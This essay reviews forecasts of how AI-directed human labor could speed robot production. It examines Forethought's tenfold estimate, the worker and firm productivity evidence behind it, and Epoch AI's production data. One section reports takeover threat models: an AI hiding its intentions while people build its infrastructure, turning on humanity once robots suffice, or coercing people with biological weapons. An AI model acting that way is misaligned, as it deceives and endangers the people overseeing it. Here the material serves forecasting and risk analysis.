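# Estimates of how AI-guided human labor would speed up robot manufacturing

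## What is AI-directed human labor, and what do the estimates measure?

AI-directed human labor is physical work that people do while AI systems instruct, monitor and coordinate them. Some forecasters expect a period in which much of the world's manufacturing runs this way. AI systems would by then be able to do the cognitive work of engineers and managers, but robots would still be unable to do most manual jobs, so people would still have to pour the concrete and install the machines for new factories. These workers would wear cameras and earpieces and follow an AI system's instructions. Much of what they built would be robots and robot factories, and the period would end when robots could do the manual work.

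Forecasters use the term "industrial explosion" for the larger process, the very fast growth in physical production that occurs when automated factories build more automated factories. The argument for it is fairly ordinary growth economics, which 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* explains plainly. Twice as many workers with twice as many tools and factories can produce about twice as much. Today, owners can reinvest output in machines but not in extra workers, and doubling the size of a factory without adding staff does not double its output. Robots that can do workers' jobs would remove this limit, since factories can make them. AI direction of people would not, because even if workers get more done and more people take up manual work, the supply of people stays about the same.

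### Why AI would still need people

Most of the estimates follow a scheme from *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), written by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar and published by Forethought, a research institute in Oxford that studies the effects of AI. They call the piece a rough research note, published to get feedback, and warn that they have lower confidence in its methods and conclusions. That warning applies to all of their numbers.

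Davidson and Hadshar expect AI to master cognitive tasks before physical ones. Cognitive tasks, especially in AI research, cover a narrower range. People also leave plenty of records of how they do them, such as documents and meeting notes, whereas data on physical tasks is expensive to gather. Purely virtual tasks avoid the practical difficulties of working in the physical world. The underlying technologies also improve at different rates. By their figures, AI chips double in computing power per dollar about every two years, and AI algorithms double in efficiency every year or less. Their figure for robot technology, perhaps one to four years per doubling, is a guess.

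Their other argument seems stronger, because it would hold even if a laboratory solved robot dexterity tomorrow. A company can run millions of copies of a powerful AI system once it has trained it, but it would need years to produce millions of humanoid robots, even with a perfect design. The world would therefore have plenty of machine intelligence for years before it had many robots.

Davidson and Hadshar describe people doing physical work under the guidance of AI systems. Each worker wears sensors, which could be just a phone with a camera and microphone, and an AI system watches the work and gives specific advice in real time. It also uses the data to find process improvements for a whole factory or industry. It can coordinate many people on a complicated project by tracking them all at once and adjusting the plan as they work. None of this requires better robots, so Davidson and Hadshar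 think this period would probably come before full automation and could in principle start quickly. In practice, they expect the pace to depend on human adaptability and regulation, among other things. Their evidence on the size of the benefit comes from differences among today's workers and firms, and they have no data on people instructed by an AI system.

The period would involve many people, since by assumption their physical labor is still useful after their cognitive labor no longer is. 80,000 Hours expects wages to boom at first in the jobs that AI cannot yet do, including many blue-collar jobs, because those jobs would be the bottleneck for everything else.

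### The three stages

Davidson and Hadshar divide the industrial explosion into three stages. The first is AI-directed human labor, which raises output by a moderate factor until it reaches the limit of how efficiently humans can work. The second is fully autonomous robot factories, where AI-directed robots and other machines replace human physical labor. The third is nanotechnology, in which very small machines build a very wide range of structures. These machines work quickly because smaller objects take less time to build.

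Today people direct production and share the physical work with specialized robots. AI systems would take over the direction, but people and robots would continue to share the physical work for a long time. As robots improved, people would do less of it, until they kept only the tasks at which they had a strong comparative advantage. Eventually robots would be better at those too. Because AI-directed human labor would decline gradually, an estimate of how long it lasts depends on which point in the decline the forecaster counts as its end.

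The autonomous stage is often called "self-replicating robots", which can be misleading. Davidson and Hadshar have in mind a set of factories whose machines make parts for other machines and which together can reproduce the whole set, not a single robot that copies itself. Many of the early robots may be humanoid, since most existing equipment suits human workers, but the authors expect large efficiency gains once designers drop that constraint.

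The authors present the scheme as a simplified outline, and they note that the sequence would stop partway if people chose not to automate all physical labor, which they think might happen. In a 2026 podcast, Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and his colleague Will MacAskill discuss the same three phases but rename the last two "autonomous replicators" and "atomically precise manufacturing".

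### Where the idea came from

The idea predates the Forethought note. In an interview released in June 2023, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked the researcher Carl Shulman whether existing robots had the dexterity to do the physical work an AI might want done. Shulman replied that there were not very many robots either, since the industry made hundreds of thousands a year. He said that of the things a human body provides, brains would be abundant and wheels could often replace legs, but hands were scarce. Robot hands were expensive and made in tiny production runs, partly because nobody had the software to control them.

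Shulman proposed human labor as a stopgap. He said that even in an advanced factory, workers spend only a limited share of their time on manual motion and much of the rest looking at things and deciding what to change. If AI took over the looking and deciding, people would become "more valuable for their hands than their heads". Someone with no training in the trade could wear a smartphone on a headset while an AI coach "beyond any human" talked them through each movement. He noted that billions of smartphones already exist and that virtual and augmented reality could also guide workers.

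Shulman described AI systems directing people in some detail. He gave a loose figure of a five- or tenfold rise in productivity, "on a naive view" that ignores the delay of building new tools for the workers. This was a spoken answer with several conditions and no worked calculation. His "first phase" also combines people under AI direction, office workers who move into manual jobs, the existing robot industry, and car plants converted to make robots. Davidson and Hadshar separate the contribution of AI direction from the speed at which robots multiply, which a forecaster has to do before asking how much difference the direction makes.

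In *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario from April 2025, the United States and China set up special economic zones in 2028 with an AI system as central planner. Displaced workers take very highly paid jobs there, and the AI instructs them through smartphones and augmented-reality glasses "in every detail of factory construction". By the end of that year the zones produce a million robots a month. The scenario's footnote on the glasses cites Shulman's interview. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, later described coached unskilled workers as a possible step on the way to robots in an interview with Luisa Rodriguez.

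These sources agree, but they are not independent. Shulman told Patel that he had advised on an earlier report by Davidson about the speed of AI progress, and that the report grew out of Shulman's own work. The scenario cites Shulman. Discussions of AI-directed labor in different places mostly come from one line of thought developed by a small group of people.

### Three different quantities

Estimates of the period measure different things, and it is easy to slide from one to another.

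Davidson and Hadshar estimate that AI direction would produce a one-time gain of about tenfold, which means it would raise the level of output but would not itself raise the later growth rate. If a country makes 100 units of goods a year and its output grows by 3% a year, a tenfold gain lifts output to 1,000 units. The following year it makes 1,030, so growth is still 3%. The gain can raise growth indirectly if people use the extra output to build more factories, but that is a further assumption.

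A robot doubling time is the time in which the number of robots, or their yearly production, doubles. It describes a rate. If a quantity grows steadily at a continuous rate g, it reaches e^(gt) times its starting value after t years. Setting e^(gT) equal to 2 and solving for T gives the doubling time:

T = ln 2 / g ≈ 0.693 / g

80,000 Hours reports a finding by the research group Epoch AI that, in a standard growth model, a general-purpose robot that costs less than $10,000 to produce would make total output grow by 30% a year. With g = 0.30, the doubling time is 0.693 / 0.30, or about 2.3 years. (If 30% is the rise from one year's total to the next, the continuous rate is ln 1.3, or 0.262, and the doubling time is 2.6 years.) At 3% a year, output takes about 23 years to double. According to Davidson and Hadshar, the latest doubling in the world's number of robots took six years, which by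 the same formula implies growth of about 12% a year.

The stock of robots and their yearly production double in the same time only when both grow at a constant rate. If factories made the same number of robots every year, the stock could double without any growth in production. In a count of robots, a welding arm also counts the same as a humanoid. The doubling time, T, can also change. Davidson and Hadshar reason that if robots become twice as easy to make, their growth rate doubles, so T falls by half.

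The remaining quantity is the number of years until human labor is no longer necessary. It depends on the other two, and a large one-time gain in production shortens the wait more when growth is slow. Suppose, for illustration, that yearly robot production has to rise a thousandfold before robots can take over, which is about ten doublings. At 2.3 years per doubling, that takes 23 years. If AI direction multiplied production by ten at the outset, a hundredfold increase would remain, or 6.6 doublings, and the wait would shrink by nearly eight years. With a doubling time of one year, the same tenfold gain would save only a little over three years.

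The thousandfold target in that example is invented, and a real one is hard to find. The relevant end point is self-sufficient AI, meaning AI with enough physical infrastructure to maintain and expand itself without human labor. A robot count alone can't show when AI reaches that point, because AI would still depend on people if even one necessary task, in chip production for instance, required human hands. In *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*, the second half of Patel's interview, Shulman called industrial infrastructure that can regrow itself "a very extreme technological demand" and pointed to the huge supply chains behind semiconductor plants. He said such infrastructure would have to be very large with present technology, unless AI first developed something more advanced.

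### Why the length of the period matters

Part of the interest is economic. 80,000 Hours argues that without robots, the gains from more AI would taper off once everyone had a hundred experts checking every small decision and another chip earned less than it cost. Davidson and Hadshar add that progress in some technologies may not speed up until the industrial explosion has begun, because researchers need physical equipment to run experiments. More industry also produces more energy and chips, which speed up AI progress. They see large benefits in cheap physical labor, including relief from hunger and disease, which a delay would postpone.

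Speed also affects who holds power. Davidson and Hadshar write that if the industrial explosion goes fast, a country that leads in AI and robotics could quickly gain a decisive economic and military advantage over everyone else. All else equal, a faster build-out would also let a hostile AI overthrow humanity sooner, since many of the routes to a takeover run through AI control of new physical infrastructure. Shulman told Patel that people can physically destroy the server an AI runs on, however capable the AI is, until it has robust infrastructure independent of humans or has gained control of human society. If AI direction makes workers more productive at building robots, AI will be able to do without those workers sooner.

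People also disagree about whether dependence on human labor would hold back a hostile AI. Shulman thought it offered limited protection. If AI systems hid their intentions, people would keep building robots and supply chains for them, and would find out only when the machines stopped taking orders. *AI 2027* describes a similar scenario, in which people work willingly and the AI turns on humanity in 2030, after the robot economy no longer needs them. An AI that revealed its intentions early might threaten people with biological weapons, or offer technology to a lagging country in return for factories and labor. Shulman agreed with Patel that relying on human supply chains would be a weakness for AI systems early on, but he thought the main value of this reliance was that it gives governments a chance to regulate AI development before any of this begins.

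## How much more could each worker produce under AI direction?

Forethought builds its tenfold gain from three factors. AI direction would make individual workers about twice as productive, better planning would make firms about three times as productive, and office workers moving into manual jobs would roughly double the workforce.

| Factor | Increase in physical output |
|---|---|
| More productive workers | about 2x |
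| Better-run organizations | about 3x |
| More manual workers | about 2x |
| Total | about 10x |

The factors multiply to 12, which Forethought reports as about 10. The rounding is harmless because none of the inputs is precise. Multiplying the factors is more questionable because it assumes that the gains don't overlap, and they might. A firm can be productive partly because it employs good workers, in which case the gap between firms already includes some of the gap between workers.

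The other two factors multiply to six, so the total would fall from 12 to 6 if AI direction made nobody individually more productive, and to 9 if the worker factor were 1.5. So the total doesn't depend very heavily on the worker factor, but that factor is the only one of the three that comes from an AI system telling people what to do with their hands.

### Where the factor of two comes from

Part of Forethought's evidence is that US laborers earn $13 to $26 an hour. If pay follows productivity, the best-paid laborers produce twice as much as the worst-paid. But the factor is supposed to compare the best workers with the average. The same note also puts a US manual laborer's pay at about $40,000 a year, or about $19 an hour over a full-time year of 2,080 hours. A laborer on $26 an hour earns only about 1.35 times that.

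Pay measures productivity only loosely. It also varies with the local cost of living and with how unpleasant the work is, which would make workers look more different in productivity than they are. When an employer pays everyone on a crew the same wage, real differences in their productivity don't show up in their pay.

The better evidence comes from records of what people in the same job produce. The usual measure of spread is the standard deviation, which describes how far workers typically fall from the average. On a normal distribution (the familiar bell curve), a worker who is k standard deviations above the mean produces:

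multiple of the mean = 1 + k × (standard deviation / mean)

For one set of mostly manual jobs, Forethought uses a standard deviation of 20% of the mean, taken from a 1983 paper by the psychologists Frank Schmidt and John Hunter. Three standard deviations above the mean (k = 3) gives a multiple of 1 + 3 × 0.2, or 1.6. Another study gives 1.9. Forethought rounds up to 2, partly because AI might make people more productive than today's best workers.

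Forethought places a worker three standard deviations above the mean at the 99.97th percentile. The correct figure on a normal curve is the 99.87th, or about one worker in 740 instead of one in 3,300. The error hardly matters, because the 99.97th percentile is about 3.4 standard deviations above the mean, which would give a multiple of 1.7.

The choice of three standard deviations matters more. It assumes AI would bring the average worker up to a level that one person in 740 reaches now. For firms, Forethought uses only two standard deviations, because AI could not quickly improve things like a firm's equipment. The same caution seems reasonable for workers, since AI could not quickly improve their bodies.

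Forethought also gives a range of two to six for the gap between average and best manual workers. The top of that range appears to include the threefold factor for firms already (2 × 3 = 6), so using it in the table in place of the 2 would count that factor twice.

### The warehouse behind the 1.9

The figure of 1.9 comes from *It does not matter how hard you work* (Sheveleva, Jones and Harris, 2023), which covers one job in one British warehouse. The study uses a large retailer's records of staff who moved products from deliveries into storage. The work was manual and needed few formal qualifications. Everyone used the same technology and worked independently. Over 230 days from January 2019, an electronic system logged 2.6 million transactions by 540 workers, with the number of units moved and the seconds taken each time.

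Speed depended on the product as well as the person, so Sheveleva and colleagues fitted a statistical model that separated the two. In simplified form, it is:

log(units per second) = worker effect + product effect + time effect + error

The model also controlled for factors such as workstation and contract type. The worker effects had a standard deviation of 0.22. Because the model used logarithms, a worker k standard deviations above the middle is faster by a factor of e^(0.22k). For k = 3, that factor is e^0.66, or about 1.9, which is probably how Forethought got its number.

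The paper contains a second figure of 1.9 that is easy to confuse with the first. On products of average difficulty, workers at the 90th percentile were 1.9 times as productive as workers at the 10th. This ratio compares good workers with poor ones, so it doesn't directly measure how far the best workers are above the average.

The multiple falls quite a lot with a less extreme target:

| Standard deviations above the mean | Percentile on a normal curve | Multiple if the standard deviation is 20% of the mean | Multiple from the warehouse worker effects |
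|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84th | 1.2 | 1.25 |
| 2 | 98th | 1.4 | 1.55 |
| 3 | 99.87th | 1.6 | 1.9 |

One worker in 740 is at the level in the bottom row, so a warehouse with 540 workers may not have had one. The 1.9 is therefore an extrapolation.

Sheveleva and colleagues set out to show how much the task matters. The average worker was 4.6 times as productive on easy products (the 90th percentile of the product effects) as on hard ones (the 10th). Taken alone, differences between products explained over half of the variation in speed, while differences between workers explained about 12%. An AI coach can't do much about the differences between products, because someone still has to unpack the hard ones.

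The result also casts doubt on studies that record only each worker's total output, because a person who happens to get easy tasks looks skilled. The model fitted better when each worker's skill could vary by product, so an AI system that allocates work should still help somewhat by giving people the products that suit them.

### Could the best workers be much better than this?

The risk researcher David Manheim objected that Forethought's conclusion followed from its assumption that output is normally distributed, which implies that practically nobody produces many times the average. Output might instead be fat-tailed, with far more extreme performers. In that case, the best workers could be so far ahead that a factor of two would badly understate the gain from using AI to bring others up to their level. Manheim granted that most productivity studies measure kinds of performance in which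 fat tails cannot appear.

Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours who has published his own estimates of robot production, replied that the studies he had seen usually found that workers' output was normally distributed, even when researchers tried to use objective measures. He had seen clearly skewed distributions only in relatively elite knowledge work. He agreed that the true spread could be larger, because the measures miss effects such as a worker's influence on team morale.

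Both could be right. A person can only lift so many boxes in an hour, so nobody's box count will be ten times the average. But if a worker thinks of a better layout that doubles everybody's speed, that contribution would not appear in the worker's own count. The distribution of contributions would then have a real fat tail that would not show up in the studies. Under AI direction, however, the AI system would design the layout, and Forethought counts that gain under better-run firms. Todd's evidence therefore seems more relevant for the worker factor alone.

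In its appendix, Forethought uses a different study to estimate how productive AI-directed robots would be. Forethought says the study shows that a worker one standard deviation up is twice as productive as the median worker. Workers two and three standard deviations up are 7 and 25 times as productive as the median, so the factor for robots could be higher than two. However, these numbers come from research that rejects the normal distribution, which the note's main text relies on.

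*The Best and the Rest* (O'Boyle and Aguinis, 2012) compared how well a normal curve and a power law fitted individual performance in 198 samples covering 633,263 people. Under a power law, a small group produces a large share of the total. The power law fitted better in 186 of the samples, but the people in them were researchers, entertainers, politicians and athletes, not factory or construction workers.

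The figures 2, 7 and 25 come from a sample of 490,185 researchers and are differences from the median number of papers published in leading journals. Forethought misread them as multiples of the median. A researcher at the 84th percentile had published two more papers than the median researcher, and one at about the 99.9th had published 25 more. The researchers averaged just under two papers each and about two thirds of them fell below the average, so the median was apparently one paper. The actual multiples would then be about 3, 8 and 26. The correction slightly widens the gap between top researchers and the median, but the figures still describe academic publishing and are a poor guide to bricklaying.

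Athletes' performance is physical, like manual work, but O'Boyle and Aguinis measured it with things like Olympic medals, tournament wins and career points. A swimmer who is 1% faster than everyone else can win most of the medals, while a bricklayer who is 1% faster lays 1% more bricks. Career totals also depend on how long someone stays in the sport. When O'Boyle and Aguinis looked at single seasons within single teams, the power law still fitted better in 84 of 94 cases, although these samples had at most 30 athletes each.

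Beck, Beatty and Sackett (2014) made a broader version of this complaint in *On the Distribution of Job Performance*. They argued that the extreme results may have come from the performance measures O'Boyle and Aguinis chose, and listed seven criteria a measure must meet before it can support conclusions about how job performance is distributed.

Factories may be an exception even on the power-law view. O'Boyle and Aguinis suggested that outstanding performers may not emerge in some industries. In twentieth-century manufacturing, for example, quotas, union limits and assembly lines kept everyone's output close to the average. Manheim's objection therefore still has some force, because records from an assembly line can't show how fast its best worker would go without the line. But an AI system that only instructed the workers would not let the best one reach that speed unless someone also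 changed the line.

For workers three standard deviations above average to produce ten times as much as the typical worker, the worker effects would need a standard deviation of about 0.77 (ln 10 / 3). In the warehouse it was 0.22. Other manual jobs could well have a wider spread than unpacking, but it would have to be about 3.5 times as wide.

### How much of the difference can instruction remove?

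The gain from AI direction depends on how much better the best workers are and how much of their advantage AI can pass on to everyone else. Some of it should be easy to pass on. Experienced workers know which step comes next and what a badly fitted part looks like, and an AI system could tell a beginner the same things. It could also catch mistakes early and save people from waiting for a supervisor.

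Strength and stamina are different, since instruction can't supply them. Dexterity comes partly from practice. An AI system can tell a new welder where to hold the torch and how fast to move it, but the welder's hands will still shake. Replying to a reader, a co-author of the Forethought note accepted that it is unclear whether AI instruction alone could raise workers to the level of top workers.

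If instruction closed half the gap between average workers and those producing 1.6 to 1.9 times the mean, the worker factor would be about 1.3 to 1.45. With Forethought's other factors unchanged, the total would be 7.8 to 8.7, still near ten.

It is harder to tell how much AI direction could raise output by motivating workers. An AI system could watch workers constantly and report slow ones, which would make many people work faster. But the British warehouse already logged every transaction and paid bonuses for output above a threshold, and Sheveleva and colleagues measured the differences between workers that remained. They couldn't separate ability from motivation in those differences. They also had no data on how long people had been in the job, so some of the differences may come from experience, which a good coach could partly replace.

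Forethought acknowledges that people might lose freedom and other things they value if productivity rose this way. It also suggests that close direction could make workers more interchangeable and narrow the differences in their pay.

The share of a job that consists of thinking also limits how much AI direction can raise output. If a worker spends a fraction s of the day deciding, checking and waiting, and AI direction eliminates all of that time without speeding up the physical work, output rises by a factor of 1 / (1 − s). Through saved time alone, doubling output would require s to be 50%, and Shulman's loose figure of five- to tenfold would require 80% to 90%.

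A mechanic facing an unfamiliar machine might well spend half the day working out what is wrong. But output is easiest to count in repetitive jobs, such as unpacking boxes, where there is the least to explain. Building a new kind of robot factory would involve a lot of unfamiliar installation work, so AI direction could help there more than the warehouse numbers suggest. This is the best reason to think that a factor of two could be too low, but it is a guess, because none of these studies has data on such jobs.

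In some plants, the worker's speed makes little difference to output. Chemical works and metal smelters typically run around the clock already, and the equipment sets the pace.

### Other workers and other countries

The output records cover only people who already hold the job. Employers have usually turned away some unsuitable applicants, and some of those they hired will have left. Output would vary more among people hired without selection, and there would be many of them in the period Forethought describes, as former office workers took manual jobs.

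AI instruction might raise new workers' output by much more than a factor of two, but they would also start from a lower level. When Forethought counts a doubled workforce as doubled output, it in effect treats new workers as equal to experienced ones. AI direction would have to bring them up to that level before it could raise them above today's average. Some of the gains from coaching beginners would therefore be needed just to justify the workforce factor, and counting those gains again under the worker factor would be a mistake.

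Forethought's pay figures also come from a single country, and manual workers' output differs far more between rich and poor countries than within an American firm. A reader of the note asked why a company could not hire low-skilled workers cheaply in India and use AI training and direction to make them highly productive. One author agreed that the analysis fits the United States better and might be too conservative for other countries, but added that something other than workers' ability may be holding down output in those countries, in which case instruction would not fix it.

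### Trials of AI help with physical work

Comparisons between workers can show only how much room there is for improvement. Measuring the effect of AI help requires an experiment. In February 2026, Hong and colleagues published a randomized trial of AI assistance with 153 novices in a biology laboratory. Laboratory work is a reasonable test of AI direction because it combines written procedures with careful handling, and a beginner can understand a procedure but still spoil the sample through poor handling.

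The trial's results may not apply to factory work, however. Novices have more to learn than the average worker, whom Forethought uses as its starting point, so even a large benefit for novices would not imply that experienced workers could double their output. Being able to complete a laboratory procedure is also different from completing more procedures per hour. The AI models dated from mid-2025, so the trial can't show what later systems would do.

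A direct test of the factor of two would give AI instruction to a random half of a group of experienced workers and leave everyone's machines unchanged. It would also have to record what each person was working on, because in the British warehouse, moving someone from hard products to easy ones more than doubled their output.

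## How much could better-run firms and a larger workforce add?

Better-run firms are the largest of Forethought's three factors. If an AI system could organize a factory as well as today's best managers, it could do the same for every factory. Forethought estimates this would make the average firm about three times as productive.

The estimate rests on three papers about how much firms differ in productivity. From their standard deviations, Forethought calculates that a firm that moved up by two standard deviations would become 1.7 to 3.7 times as productive. On a normal curve, this would put an average firm ahead of about 98% of firms. Forethought used three deviations for workers but only two for firms, because AI could not improve a firm's machines as quickly as its planning. Using three for firms as well would raise the range to about 2 to 7 times.

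### What the three papers measure

Economists measure a firm's productivity in two main ways. Labor productivity is output per hour of work, so a plant with better machines scores higher even if its managers are no better. Total factor productivity (TFP) compares output with all the inputs a researcher can measure. Syverson (2010), in *What Determines Productivity?*, writes it as the A in this formula:

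output = A × F(capital, labor, materials)

If two plants have the same machines, staff and materials and one makes twice as much, its A is twice as high.

Forethought's sources use both measures. *Productivity Dispersion, Entry, and Growth in U.S. Manufacturing Industries* (Cunningham, Foster and colleagues, 2021) compares American plants within the same industry. Syverson surveyed earlier research on why businesses differ, including his own work on American plants. *Rekindling US productivity for a new era* (Atkins, White and colleagues, 2023), a McKinsey Global Institute report, compares leading manufacturers with laggards.

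All three give ratios between good and poor performers, which overstate how far the good ones are above the middle. If the logarithm of productivity follows a normal curve, the 25th and 75th percentiles are 1.35 standard deviations apart, and the 10th and 90th are 2.56 apart. A gain of two standard deviations then multiplies productivity by:

ratio^(2 / 1.35) for the first pair, or ratio^(2 / 2.56) for the second

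| Source | Comparison | Measure | Ratio | Gain from two standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syverson | 90th and 10th percentiles | TFP | 1.92 | 1.7 |
| Cunningham and colleagues | 75th and 25th percentiles | TFP | 1.7 | 2.2 |
| Cunningham and colleagues | 75th and 25th percentiles | Output per hour | 2.4 | 3.7 |
| Atkins and colleagues | 90th and 10th percentiles | Output per hour | 5.4 | 3.7 |

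The last column is calculated from the published ratios and doesn't appear in the papers, but it matches Forethought's range, with TFP giving the low end and output per hour the high end. Forethought's 3 is nearer the high end, and output per hour includes gains from better machines as well as better management. Using two deviations instead of three roughly allows for this, but using TFP would be more direct because it already accounts for the machines.

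The lower numbers can still understate how much more a better-run factory would produce, because TFP counts materials as an input and the factory would buy more steel as it made more goods. Suppose materials and energy make up half of a plant's costs and it can buy as much of them as it needs. Under the usual Cobb-Douglas version of the formula, output from the same workers and machines then rises by the square of the TFP gain. If TFP rises by a factor of 1.7, output rises by a factor of nearly 3, and a factor of 2.2 becomes nearly 5. A factor of three is therefore a fair summary of how far ahead the best plants are, as long as suppliers could keep up.

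The data also have some smaller problems. The figures cover only manufacturing, for which the Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes data on 86 industries, but new robot factories would also need construction and mining. The McKinsey ratio is hard to interpret because a footnote defines leaders and laggards by productivity growth, while the main text describes productivity levels. *Dispersion in Dispersion* (Cunningham, Foster and colleagues, 2022), a companion paper on the American plants, reports smaller gaps when larger plants are given more weight. Larger plants make more of the goods, so the gain in total output would probably be smaller too.

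### Why the best firms are ahead

These papers describe gaps between firms. Forethought needs to know how much of those gaps an AI system could close, which depends on what causes them.

Price differences don't explain away the productivity gap between plants, and they may hide some of it. Plant records usually show revenue instead of the quantity of goods, so a plant that can charge more because it has few competitors looks more productive. AI direction couldn't give every firm that advantage. But Syverson points out that studies using physical quantities find even larger gaps, because efficient plants tend to sell at lower prices.

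Differences in products are harder to dismiss. One industry in the American data is "semiconductor and other electronic component manufacturing". It could include both a plant that makes advanced chips and one that makes simple components, and better planning would not turn one into the other. Atkins and colleagues report that the leading semiconductor manufacturers are 38 times as productive as the least productive ones. Management probably explains little of that gap.

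Location seems less important. Cunningham and colleagues report in the companion paper that a plant's location, size and age leave most of the gap unexplained. Other possible causes include management, production methods, product appeal, worker quality and the cost of adopting new technology. They did not try to estimate how much each contributes. Atkins and colleagues cite research that leading firms invest 2.6 times as much as others in technology and in intangibles such as research. AI might make the research much cheaper, but the firm would still have to buy or build the equipment.

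Some of the gap is also temporary. Syverson reports coefficients of about 0.6 to 0.8 when researchers use a plant's TFP in one year to predict its TFP in the next. This means that a plant keeps, on average, about 60% to 80% of its lead from one year to the next. The rest of the lead may come from a large order or an error in the records, which an AI system can't teach other firms to reproduce.

Robot manufacturing would probably resemble a young, high-tech industry. Cunningham and colleagues found that a surge of new plants in such industries was followed by wider gaps in TFP and slower productivity growth over the next two years. The gaps then narrowed and growth seemed to recover, although the evidence for the recovery was weaker. The researchers interpret this pattern as firms trying different methods, with the unsuccessful firms eventually closing. A wide gap between robot makers might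 therefore mean that nobody had yet found the best way to make robots. AI systems could share results between factories much faster than rival firms do now, but factories would still have to run the experiments.

### What happened when plants got better management

The most direct evidence comes from a field experiment in India that the economist Nicholas Bloom and his colleagues described in *Does Management Matter?* (2013). They gave randomly chosen textile plants several months of free consulting, while the comparison plants received only a short assessment. The consultants introduced fairly ordinary practices, such as recording defects, maintaining machines on a schedule and tracking stock. Productivity in the plants that received the full help rose by 17% in the first year.

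A factory would need seven successive gains of 17% to triple its productivity (1.17^7 = 3.0). The Indian plants probably also had more room to improve than American plants would have. Syverson cites an average TFP ratio between plants at the 90th and 10th percentiles of more than 5 in India and 1.92 in the United States.

There are good reasons to expect more from AI. The consultants left after a few months, and the owners could ignore their advice. An AI system could stay permanently, watch every machine and redesign both the product and the whole process for making it. It could also coordinate the factory with its suppliers, which no consultant in a single plant can do. So 17% is more useful as a low estimate than as a forecast. Still, the 17% was measured in ordinary plants after their management improved, whereas the threefold figure depends on the assumption that an average plant could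 catch up with a leading one.

### Do the worker and firm gains overlap?

Forethought multiplies the firm factor by the worker factor of two. These factors measure partly different things, since the studies behind the worker factor compare people doing the same job, mostly within one firm. But they overlap because good firms tend to have good workers. Atkins and colleagues say that leading firms attract more skilled people and invest more in them. The plant data count an expert's hour the same as a novice's, so any difference in skill shows up as a difference between plants.

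If AI instruction had already brought everyone up to the level of the best workers, a firm would gain nothing more from having the better recruits of a leading firm. The firm factor should then exclude that part of the lead. If workers at leading firms are w times as productive as average workers, the total becomes:

total = worker factor × (firm factor / w) × workforce factor

With Forethought's values of 2, 3 and 2:

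| How much better workers at leading firms are (w) | Total |
|---|---|
| No better | 12 |
| 1.2 times | 10 |
| 1.5 times | 8 |
| 2 times | 6 |

The bottom row is an extreme case because it assumes a leading firm staffs its whole factory with workers as good as the best anywhere. A value of about 1.2 seems more plausible, and correcting for this double counting would then reduce the total by about a sixth. Another overlap is harder to quantify. If an AI system stops people from waiting for parts, the same saved time could be counted both as higher output per worker and as better organization of the firm.

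Elsewhere in the same note, Forethought calls the combined sixfold gain from workers and firms aggressive for factories that build other factories, because new factories are hard to build quickly. It uses a factor of two to four instead. With a doubled workforce, the one-time gain would be four- to eightfold.

### Office workers in manual jobs

Forethought says that the switch of office workers to manual jobs "could easily be another 2X" but gives no calculation. A simple one would be:

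workforce factor = 1 + (office workers per manual worker) × (share who switch) × (their output relative to existing workers)

The United States could possibly double its supply of manual labor. Roughly three in five American workers have managerial, professional, sales or office jobs, and about one in five works in construction, maintenance, production or transport. That is about three office workers for each manual worker, although the categories are imperfect (nurses count as professionals, for example). If a third of the office workers switched to manual work and were as productive as existing manual workers, the supply of manual labor would double. If a fifth switched and were 80% as productive, it would grow by about half.

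The International Labour Organization estimates that about a quarter of the world's workers are in farming and another quarter in industry. Many of the others cook, clean, drive or serve in shops. A reader of the Forethought note objected that manual workers far outnumber knowledge workers globally. If there were two manual workers for every office worker, the manual workforce would grow by a factor of only 1.5 even if every office worker switched.

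The same reader expected many office workers to live on unemployment benefits or a basic income instead of taking manual jobs. High wages would persuade some of them, though people with savings could afford to refuse. Others would be unable to do heavy work or unwilling to move near the factories. The reader suggested subsistence farmers as another source of labor, since factories could offer them much higher pay and tractors could replace them on the land. But someone would have to make the tractors first, and farmers already do manual work, so moving them to factories would not increase the number of manual workers.

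Doubling the workforce of one industry is much easier. Manufacturing accounted for only 12% of American employment in 2019, according to Atkins and colleagues, so moving another 12% of the country's workers into factories would double the manufacturing workforce. That could be enough to expand robot production rapidly. But Forethought's factor describes all physical output, which would not double. If the new workers came from construction, other physical output would fall.

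Additional workers also need machines to work with. Forethought estimates that human labor accounts for very roughly half the cost of producing machines and other physical capital. If output depends equally on labor and capital in the Cobb-Douglas formula, doubling the workers without adding machines multiplies output by 2^0.5, or about 1.4. Factories that now run only during the day could gain more than that by adding a night shift, but other factories couldn't double their output until they had more machines.

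### A range for the total

The totals below are illustrative calculations that combine the evidence on all three factors. They come from none of the sources.

| Factor | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| More productive workers | 1.3 | 1.5 | 2 |
| Better-run firms | 1.2 | 1.7 | 3 |
| More manual workers | 1.1 | 1.4 | 2 |
| Total | 1.7 | 3.6 | 12 |

The low case assumes that instruction closes about half of the smaller estimated gap between average and top workers. It also assumes that AI improves firms about as much as the consultants improved the Indian plants, and that few office workers switch. These assumptions are probably too pessimistic for an AI system that can do all the planning and engineering.

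In the central case, firms close half of a threefold gap, measured in logarithms, which gives a factor of about 1.7 (√3). The other half allows for differences in products and equipment, temporary good fortune and overlap with the worker factor. There is no good evidence that half is the right share. The workforce factor of 1.4 could represent either a doubled workforce with the same machines or 40% more workers with enough machines for all of them.

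The high case is Forethought's unrounded figure and assumes that the three factors don't overlap. The total could be higher, because AI might organize factories better than any existing firm does. But a total near ten requires all three factors to be close to their high values. If the firm factor alone fell to its central value, the total would be 6.8.

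## How fast could people scale up robot production without AI direction?

Measuring the gain from AI direction requires a forecast of robot production under ordinary management. The most detailed is Epoch AI's *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026). Denain and Rivière suppose that robots become able to do most manual tasks within the next few years. Demand for robots would then rise suddenly and sharply, and money would hardly limit production any more, but people would still have to build the factories and make the parts. They assume that ordinary engineers, managers and workers do this, and they mostly leave out robots that help to build other robots.

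### How many robots people make now

Epoch's starting point is production in 2025 and the trend over the three years before it:

| Robot type | Production in 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | about 16,000 | 6 months |
| Quadrupeds (four-legged robots) | about 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | about 570,000 | about 8 years |
| Drones | about 16 million | about 2.7 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | about 33 million | about 3.5 years |

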